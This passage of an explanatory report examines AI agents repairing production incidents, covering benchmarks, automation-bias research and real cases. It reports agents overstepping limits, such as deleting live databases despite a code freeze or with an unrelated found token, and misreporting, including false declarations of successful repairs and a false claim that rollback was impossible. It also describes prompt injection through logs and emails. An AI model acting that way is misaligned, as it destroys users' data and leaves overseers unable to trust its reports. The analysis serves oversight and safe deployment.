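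Agents also overlooked second faults. In 595 trials of the twelve tasks with more than one fault, they carried out only part of the reference repair. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

The researchers also created a version of one task that no agent could solve. A hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair lasted. In 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved six times. Before each false report, the agent had run a test on the database that happened to pass just before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

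A single successful test can be equally misleading when a fault affects only some requests. In the checkout incident, two-thirds of payments still succeeded at 18:05. An agent could have made one test payment, seen it go through and closed the incident without repairing anything. To confirm a repair, it would need to monitor the error rate across many payments, over a period that includes the conditions that caused the failure.

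### More reasoning or a newer model

Giving a model more time to reason did not help much. Across the eight models in Incident-Arena that had the same five reasoning settings, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The improvement in pass rate could be due to chance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had six settings, improved substantially, from 23% to 42%.

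Agents may still need some reasoning to make repairs. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth tested six models on TraceRoot, a benchmark with five incidents. The agent reads logs and edits the faulty source code, and a program then reproduces the original failure to check whether the patch works. The three models that used reasoning repaired all five incidents, while the three that didn't use it repaired only one each, mainly because they never finished.

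TraceRoot has only five incidents, too few to measure small differences between models. It is also closer to ordinary debugging than to most on-call work, because the agent has to correct code. Still, the difference between one success and five suggests that turning reasoning off could matter much more than choosing between the higher reasoning settings.

In Incident-Arena, using a newer model made a larger difference than raising the reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of trials, while Opus 5.5 passed 54% at a slightly lower average cost. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, but Astra cost about 30% more per trial. Each developer's models ran in that developer's own coding agent, so improvements in the agent software may account for some of the gain.

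### Many faults at once

On-call engineers sometimes face several incidents at once. *SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark with continuously injected faults, tests this more severely than the others. Tian and colleagues inject about 60 faults over an hour, then continue the run for 30 minutes without new ones. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

The score gives partial credit for each fault:

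Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

N is the number of faults, and Σ sums the fraction over all of them. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent linked it to a relevant alert, b is 1 if the agent named the right service and the exact component or setting at fault, and c is 1 if its repair worked before the fault disappeared; otherwise each is 0. Because the formula multiplies these values, a diagnosis counts only if the agent also linked the alert, and a repair counts only if both earlier steps were correct. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected password, d is 1 and the score is halved.

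Suppose a run has four faults. The agent links the first to an alert, diagnoses it correctly and repairs it, which earns 1 point. It links the second to an alert but blames the wrong setting, which earns a third of a point. It misses the other two. The score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or 33.3. One forbidden operation would reduce it to 16.7.

The researchers tested ten methods on three applications. Keep-agent running Kimi K2.5 scored highest, at 41.3. It used rules to group the alerts and called the model once per round to diagnose them and plan repairs. A rule-based runbook with no language model came second, at 33.5. It followed a fixed table, for example rolling back a service with many errors and restarting one that had crashed. Codex and Claude Code scored between 8.1 and 20.4 with the two models tested.

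These scores mostly reflect triage and diagnosis. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and the runbook had the highest rate. Another agent, ORBIT, scored about 26 without repairing any faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so for three.

The agents that did act often chose the right service but the wrong remedy, much like the models in R2Act that made invalid plans after correct diagnoses. A simple agent running Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, and 44 of them targeted services whose faults it never repaired.

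Even the right repair could come too late. In one run, a service was trying to start from a software version that did not exist, and rolling back would have fixed the problem. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety software rejected. It started the rollback at minute 52, and the fault disappeared at minute 54, before the repair could take effect.

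The time limits partly explain the low repair rates. For the few faults that agents repaired, the median repair time was about 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method and model. Many other faults had disappeared by then. The 110-second limit on each session also made it harder to investigate a problem or wait for a repair to take effect.

Another limitation is that Tian and colleagues tested only two low-cost models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, spending less than $8 on each run. The strongest models might do considerably better.

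The simple agent repaired a much larger share of faults under lighter conditions. It repaired 50% when a run had five faults that stayed active until the end, and 18% when there were ten. In the full test, the same agent and model repaired 0.6%. The shorter runs also had a different schedule and environment, so the number of faults was probably not the only reason for the improvement.

Tian and colleagues also compared the number of user requests that failed or were slow with the number in a run where no agent intervened. The results ranged from 77% to 151% of that number, so some runs seemed to leave users worse off. But the figure was still 124% for a method that carried out only five actions in three runs. The measure probably varies a lot by chance, since the researchers had only one run without an agent for each comparison.

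### Comparing agents with database administrators

Most of these tests do not show whether an engineer would have done better. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for database administration. It tested eight automated systems and human database administrators on 106 problems created on live PostgreSQL databases. To pass, an agent had to restore the database or remove the fault without violating safety constraints.

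The human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Across all 848 automated runs, agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7%, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and did so safely in 12.4%. Over a third of the successful outcomes therefore involved a safety violation. The safe success rate was 19.6% on easy problems and 7.6% on hard ones.

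This is strong evidence that the tested systems could not replace a database specialist on these problems. But it does not show how an ordinary on-call engineer, who may know much less about databases, would perform. Two of the automated systems used GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the newest models.

Newer models can still struggle with database repairs. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 problems in live databases. An agent using GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 56.24, and most agents scored below 45. The score combines how well the database performs after the repair with the quality of the agent's written diagnosis, so it is not the percentage of databases repaired. The researchers also deliberately chose problems that had challenged an earlier agent.

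### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 100% on SREGym-Lite. On Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 64.3% and Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. The surrounding software differed, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Incident-Arena also has different tasks, and its safety gate rejects many repairs that restore the service.

| Test | Best automated result | Model | What the agent must achieve |
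|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym-Lite | 100% | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5 | Name the cause and repair one of 17 faults |
| TraceRoot | 5 of 5 | Three reasoning models | Patch the code so that the original failure no longer occurs |
| Incident-Arena | 64.3% | GPT-6 Astra | Restore service with a lasting repair and only permitted changes |
| SREGym | 60.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Name the cause and repair one of 90 problems |
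| DiagDBench | 56.24 points | GPT-6 Astra | Restore database performance and explain the problem well |
| SRE-Marathon | 41.3 points | Kimi K2.5 | Link alerts, diagnose and repair faults before they disappear |
| DBA-Bench | 17.9% | Not comparable with the newest models | Repair a database without violating safety constraints |

Some earlier tests of repairs were easier to pass. Fu and colleagues note that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, while the original ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting services without correcting the defect. SREGym also checks that the fault is gone. Incident-Arena goes further and restarts the service or triggers the fault again.

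A test can also make a repair unrealistically difficult. Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks that create symptoms with a separate fault-injection tool, because the only remedy may be to stop that tool. One benchmark they criticise for this is *MicroRemed*, in which the models wrote repair scripts. Its low scores may be partly due to faults that an ordinary repair could not remove.

The high scores show that current agents can repair some faults in a live system without help. They are less informative about incidents where several things fail at once or a repair has side effects the test does not measure. A team that wants to give an agent write access could recreate some of its own past incidents in a test environment and apply checks like Incident-Arena's. It should keep traffic running after the agent stops, restart the affected service, and compare every change the agent made with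 those the repair required.

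## What damage can an automated repair do in production?

A bad repair can delete customers' records or take down working services. The table shows how an agent might cause each main kind of harm in the checkout incident.

| Harm | How a repair can cause it | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted data | Deleting or overwriting records | The agent deletes the unconfirmed orders to clear the backlog |
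| A wider outage | Stopping or overloading something that other services need | It restarts the shared database, and the rest of the shop goes offline |
| Destroyed evidence | Replacing a machine before anyone has copied its logs | It rebuilds the checkout servers, which erases the record of waiting requests |
| Weakened security | Loosening a rule to make an error stop | It mistakes the timeouts for blocked connections and opens the database's firewall to every address |
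| A false all-clear | Reporting success, or silencing an alert, while the fault continues | It silences the three alerts while a third of payments still fail |

When an automated repair is wrongly reported as successful, the other harms last longer because people stop looking for them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 confirmed failures of coding agents. It lists the agents' tendency to put the appearance of success ahead of correct work as one cause of the most consequential failures.

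Some of these harms are easy to contain. If an agent adds too many copies of a service, an engineer can remove them, and the company loses only a little money. Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives. The damage also depends on the blast radius, which is how much of the system and how many users a wrong action could affect. This can be hard to judge in advance because services share databases, networks and settings.

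Symptoms may also appear late. The shop's pool limit did no harm until customers arrived in the evening, so an agent that checked the service right after such a change would have found it healthy. An agent can also work so fast that it finishes a destructive command before any alert reaches a person.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that a repair to one machine can also break the rules by which several machines cooperate. For example, the copies of a database often elect a leader, the only copy that accepts new records. If an agent promotes a second copy while the leader is still running, both may accept new records, and engineers then have to reconcile the two conflicting sets.

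### The AWS disruption linked to Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a system that AWS customers use was interrupted for 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of what four people told the Financial Times. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

Kiro was probably repairing a fault. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue" on its own. The remark covers two outages, and in its public reply Amazon did not identify the original problem or Kiro's instructions.

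Deleting and rebuilding is a common remedy in a test environment, where nothing has to last. In production, the service is unavailable until the rebuild finishes. The deletion may also remove evidence of the original fault.

In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires one.

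Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

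These accounts conflict less than they seem. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose it. Amazon did not address in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, though someone who knew that customers were using the system might have looked for a smaller repair first.

The number of incidents is also in dispute. Employees described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

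### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during ordinary development. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was testing Replit, a platform that builds and hosts applications from plain-language instructions. The agent had spent nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

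Lemkin had told Replit's agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's prompt, and the agent still had access to delete the data.

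When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it may be plausible without being true. If the agent did take the empty results to mean that the database was empty, it made much the same mistake as the security agents that dismissed alerts after empty searches.

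The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and the data was recovered. Lemkin recovered it manually according to Fortune, while Replit did so according to the interview. A false report of permanent loss can cause further harm if it leads someone to abandon or overwrite the data.

### From a test environment to production

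PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

The agent found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token, a secret string that authorises requests, which it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. The deleted volume held production data.

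The backups appeared to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the disruption at 30 hours.

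Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies on Railway's behalf that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Crane blames Railway for storing the backups in the same volume as the data, but Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable while Railway held separate copies elsewhere for disasters. Even recoverable data can be missing when customers need it. On the Saturday, Railway could not yet tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he had no way of knowing about the separate copies.

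Whether the deletion was reversible depended on how someone requested it. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. A team that classifies "delete a volume" as reversible therefore has to check every way an agent could do it.

PocketOS and Lemkin were lucky to recover their data. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that wiped months of editing work from a server.

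### When the request was only for advice

An agent with write access may also start a repair when asked only for a diagnosis. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer who posts as johanstivenrengifo reports asking the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the PostgreSQL database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database.

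This is a single, unconfirmed report. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent holds every destructive operation for the user's review. The customer may have approved the change without noticing the deletion, or the safeguard may have failed or not existed yet.

Bad advice can cause an outage even if the model changes nothing. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon acknowledges that in one of its recent retail incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It does not say which incident, or whether the engineer was repairing a fault. It denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents, and says the damage was broad because its systems let one team's mistake spread too far.

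*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays press reports that suggest a wider problem. According to these reports, an internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The document does not show how many outages AI tools caused. In the one case that Amazon accepts, a model gave an engineer outdated guidance from an old page, much as a stale runbook would.

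Of these cases, only the Kiro disruption seems to have begun with an agent repairing a fault in a live service. Cursor was removing an obstacle in a test environment, and Replit's agent was building an application. Those two cases are still relevant to incident response because an on-call agent may have the same kinds of permissions and face errors that deleting something appears to fix.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

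Estimating how often agents cause harm requires an experiment. Public cases are not enough, because nobody counts the repairs that go well. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and some are demonstrations in which nobody suffered a loss.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with vague but harmless instructions. The researchers built 69 operations tasks, such as restarting a deployment, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system. The environment and the correct action were the same in every version of a task.

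For each task, the researchers listed what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and examined the agent's commands. An agent crossed a boundary if it acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required. For example, if the task was to restart one test deployment, an agent that restarted a different one would be acting on the wrong target, and an agent that restarted every deployment would be exceeding the scope. Some runs crossed both boundaries.

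The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all runs, but the detailed results show that it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. For instance, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 48.4% of all runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

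These averages also depend on how many instructions were vague, and only a quarter fully identified the target. With those instructions, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, that figure fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1% of runs. They usually picked a plausible object they could see instead of asking which one the user meant.

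Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). How often they asked for clarification varied much more between models. Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of all runs, depending on the agent software, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%.

Agents did worst on the tasks closest to incident repair. They exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs involving deployments and traffic, and in 77.2% of those involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The rate was at most 37.6% for the other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues explain that routing rules, quotas and alert settings are shared, so a change intended for one service can affect others.

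The models in this study were not the strongest available, and the researchers had switched off requests for confirmation, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a current model that works behind an approval gate. Better models do not remove the problem, though. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship when it deleted the PocketOS database, and newer models still changed forbidden settings in Incident-Arena.

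Vague targets are also normal during an incident, since an alert that checkout is failing does not identify the component to change.

### An outage caused by ordinary automation

Software without a language model can also damage a service faster than people can react. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began shortly before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database they connect to by looking up its network addresses in DNS.

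One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan that lists the addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The outage began with an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes old plans.
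3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its initial check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and DynamoDB's main address no longer led anywhere.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 am.

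Other services did not recover when DynamoDB did. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many physical machines during the outage. It tried to reconnect to them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

An automatic repair then made matters worse. New servers were starting before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks even when they were healthy. The checks alternated between failure and success, which overloaded the checking system, and software meant to move traffic away from unhealthy locations began removing working capacity from service. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9:36 am, which resolved the connection errors.

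The outage was much larger than the one linked to Kiro, and the Financial Times reports that it took many companies' applications offline, including ChatGPT. How much damage automation does depends heavily on what it controls, whether or not it includes a model.

An agent can make the slow Enactor's mistake. Suppose it reads the checkout service's configuration, reasons for five minutes and then restores an earlier version. If an engineer has deployed a fix in the meantime, the agent will undo it. Any automation that acts on an old reading carries this risk, and a model's investigation can leave a long gap between reading and acting.

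Letting a model decide what to do adds a different kind of risk. The Enactors were programmed only to apply and delete plans, whereas Cursor's agent searched for a token and composed a deletion that nobody had requested. AWS could also trace its outage to a specific defect and correct it. But an agent may choose differently the next time it faces the same incident, so one successful test is weaker evidence that it will behave safely.

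### Text that outsiders can write

Logs often record what users send to a service, such as a requested page address, a name typed into a form or a failed search query. People outside the company can therefore influence what an agent reads during an incident. A language model receives both instructions and evidence as text, so it may follow a sentence in a log as if an engineer had written it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* lists untrusted content, credentials, tool access and delegated authority among the things that combine with a model's behaviour to cause harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data to an outsider. The user did not have to click anything, because Copilot retrieved the email while handling a request. The registry records no resulting harm to customers. An incident agent also retrieves unchecked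 text every time it searches the logs.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* traces the most consequential failures to ordinary tasks, so attacks do not seem to be the main danger so far. An agent must still treat log text as untrusted. It can use a log line as evidence of what someone sent to the service, but not as authorisation for a repair. If an agent with only read access follows an instruction planted in a log, it may report a false cause or reveal confidential data. With write access, it may also change the service.

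## Do engineers notice when the model is wrong?

An engineer who reviews a diagnosis or a proposed repair can prevent much of this damage, but only if they notice the mistake. Experiments with students, pilots and doctors suggest that people often miss such mistakes. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence.

This bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. In the checkout incident, an engineer might restart the database because the agent named it as the cause, without checking the connection pool. An error of omission is missing a problem the aid did not flag. If the agent's summary left out the search server's disk, an engineer who read only the summary might let the disk fill up.

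### Experiments with simulated flights

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an influential experiment in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

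The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion implies 35% for the first group, which does not match the reported average.)

The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, or 65%. One of the 39 students in this analysis followed none, and nine followed all six.

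Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A team that measures only average performance could therefore overlook how badly people do when an aid fails.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, while its actual accuracy was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, but knowing in general that the aid could fail was not enough to stop students from following wrong instructions.

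Later reviews found similar behaviour in other fields. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained over-reliance as a problem of attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies, focusing on clinical decision aids. They note that these aids generally improve performance but can also introduce new errors.

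Experiments on how automation bias develops suggest that some people follow wrong advice because they check only part of the evidence, some because they see a contradiction and discount it, and others because they look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. A link to the pool metric would help an engineer who had not looked at it, but would be less useful to one who had looked and still followed the advice.

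### Does experience help?

Experienced people make fewer of these errors, but still make many. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

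| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the advice was wrong. According to the review, these figures do not apply directly to clinical practice, partly because the researchers invented the system's suggestions.

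Knowledge of a specific failure may help engineers notice the model's mistakes more than general experience does. Palcuie corrected Claude's mistake about the lost cache because he recognised the pattern on the graphs. An equally senior engineer who had never seen that failure might have accepted Claude's explanation and added servers.

### Advice from language models

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge answers from a language model. They gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the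 researchers asked it directly beforehand.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by accepting all its original answers.

The paper's counts also give a rough catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a human reviewer rejects. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them, or 37.5%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. The remaining 12 involved luck, outside knowledge or slips.

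Participants also seem to have rejected nearly one in five of the model's correct answers. Combining the 71% with the 72 cases implies that they gave the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model's original answer was right.

These were lay people answering questions outside their expertise, and the model was old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger model, even though the researchers had assigned it the wrong side half the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both people and models alone. The advantage there probably came partly from facts that people knew and the model lacked. An on-call engineer may know such facts about the system.

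Fluent writing may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that people can mistake polished, confident language for reliability, because models often present invented facts in the same tone as real ones. That explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

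How an engineer phrases a question can also affect whether the model gives a useful warning. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in at least 91.7% of trials when the question called for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. Requests for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale produced the warning in only one of 200 responses. If incident agents behave similarly, an engineer who asks what to do may get a confident repair plan without the caveats they would get by asking whether the evidence establishes the cause.

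### What carries over to on-call work

None of these experiments tested on-call engineers or security analysts. Operations teams have described individual cases of engineers catching errors and missing them, but these can't be used to estimate how often errors are caught. A reviewer at AWS rejected a runbook change that referred to a nonexistent log file, while an engineer in Amazon's retail business followed inaccurate advice drawn from an outdated wiki.

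The general tendency to accept a model's output without checking it probably carries over to incident response. An on-call engineer may be tired and handling several alerts while colleagues ask for updates, and this kind of mental load makes people check less. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that people rely on a model's output when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

The exact rates are less likely to apply to engineers. Engineers could catch more errors than the students did, because they know their systems better than the students knew the flight simulator and a bad repair has consequences for them. But they could also catch fewer, because the students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, while an engineer may have to write a query and interpret the result.

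### Does it help to stop the model after diagnosis?

If the agent were limited to diagnosis, the engineer would choose the repair. A 2014 meta-analysis offers some support for that arrangement. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and aviation. It used the four-stage model, which runs from acquiring information to implementing a decision, and counted a system as more automated if the system did more of the work within a stage or also took over a later one.

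For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. Systems whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With three systems, for example, tau would be 1 if performance rose significantly with each increase in automation, and 0.82 if the most automated system did better than the other two, which tied.

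| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance, but people did worse when they suddenly had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness (knowing what state the system and its automation are in) also tended to decline, though four experiments found no effect and two found an improvement. Workload tended to fall, but the reduction was not quite statistically significant, and workload increased in two experiments.

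The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, which helps them if they have to take over. They recommend keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a sudden takeover is a serious concern.

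In incident response, that boundary falls between diagnosis and the choice of repair. But the evidence for it is weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same research group, which also took part in the meta-analysis. Most of the 18 experiments used students, though the three with experts showed no clear difference.

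In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to work without it, as an engineer would if the agent became unavailable during an outage. The failure that matters most at an approval gate is a wrong proposal from an agent that still appears to work. The researchers grouped errors from following bad advice with measures of situation awareness, where the overall effect was weaker.

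Limiting the model to diagnosis would not prevent those errors. The radiologists received only analysis, in the form of a suggested rating, and most still made errors when the suggestion was wrong.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people perform with any reasonably complex system, and they prefer to derive design principles from observation. A team could take this approach by watching its own engineers work with an agent, including in incidents where the agent fails.

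The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to let engineers choose the repair if they must be ready to take over, but much less reason to expect them to catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Remedies

Telling people to check does not seem to help much. In Skitka's second flight experiment, with 144 students, half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Some crews were also told beforehand that they must verify every instruction, and others were taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the crews had two members, both responsible for monitoring.

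Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member had a significant effect. Students whose training explained the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after training that only required them to verify. Explaining the errors did not reduce omissions.

The table lists remedies that researchers tested on people or models. It describes the extra work each one requires, because the results do not isolate how many minutes that work takes.

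| Remedy | Tested on | Result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining both kinds of error | Students | A third fewer commission errors than after ordinary training | One briefing |
| "Verify" beside each instruction | Students | No significant effect | One word to read |
| A second person | Students | No significant effect | Another person's time |
| Arguments for both answers | Lay people | Better when the model was wrong, but no clear overall gain | Two arguments to read |
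| Asking the model to reconsider causes | Models | Restored warnings in 71.4% to 100% of cases | One more exchange |
| Checking each claim separately | Models | Clear gain for one of two models | Additional model calls |

#### Competing hypotheses

Recchia and colleagues showed half their participants a short argument for each answer before the conversation. These participants did better than the others when the model was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the group without the arguments, but the planned test showed no significant benefit.

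The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical overall, without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants moved less towards the model's answer, and the difference between their responses to its right and wrong answers did not grow significantly. The probabilities they assigned to their final answers were also less accurate. The median participant across both groups spent about seven minutes per question, which does not show how much time the arguments added.

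Two competing diagnoses would be most useful to an engineer if they came with a test to tell them apart. In the checkout incident, the agent could report that an overloaded database would make queries slow, while an exhausted connection pool would make requests wait before their queries start. The engineer could then use one trace to tell within seconds which diagnosis was right.

#### Linked evidence

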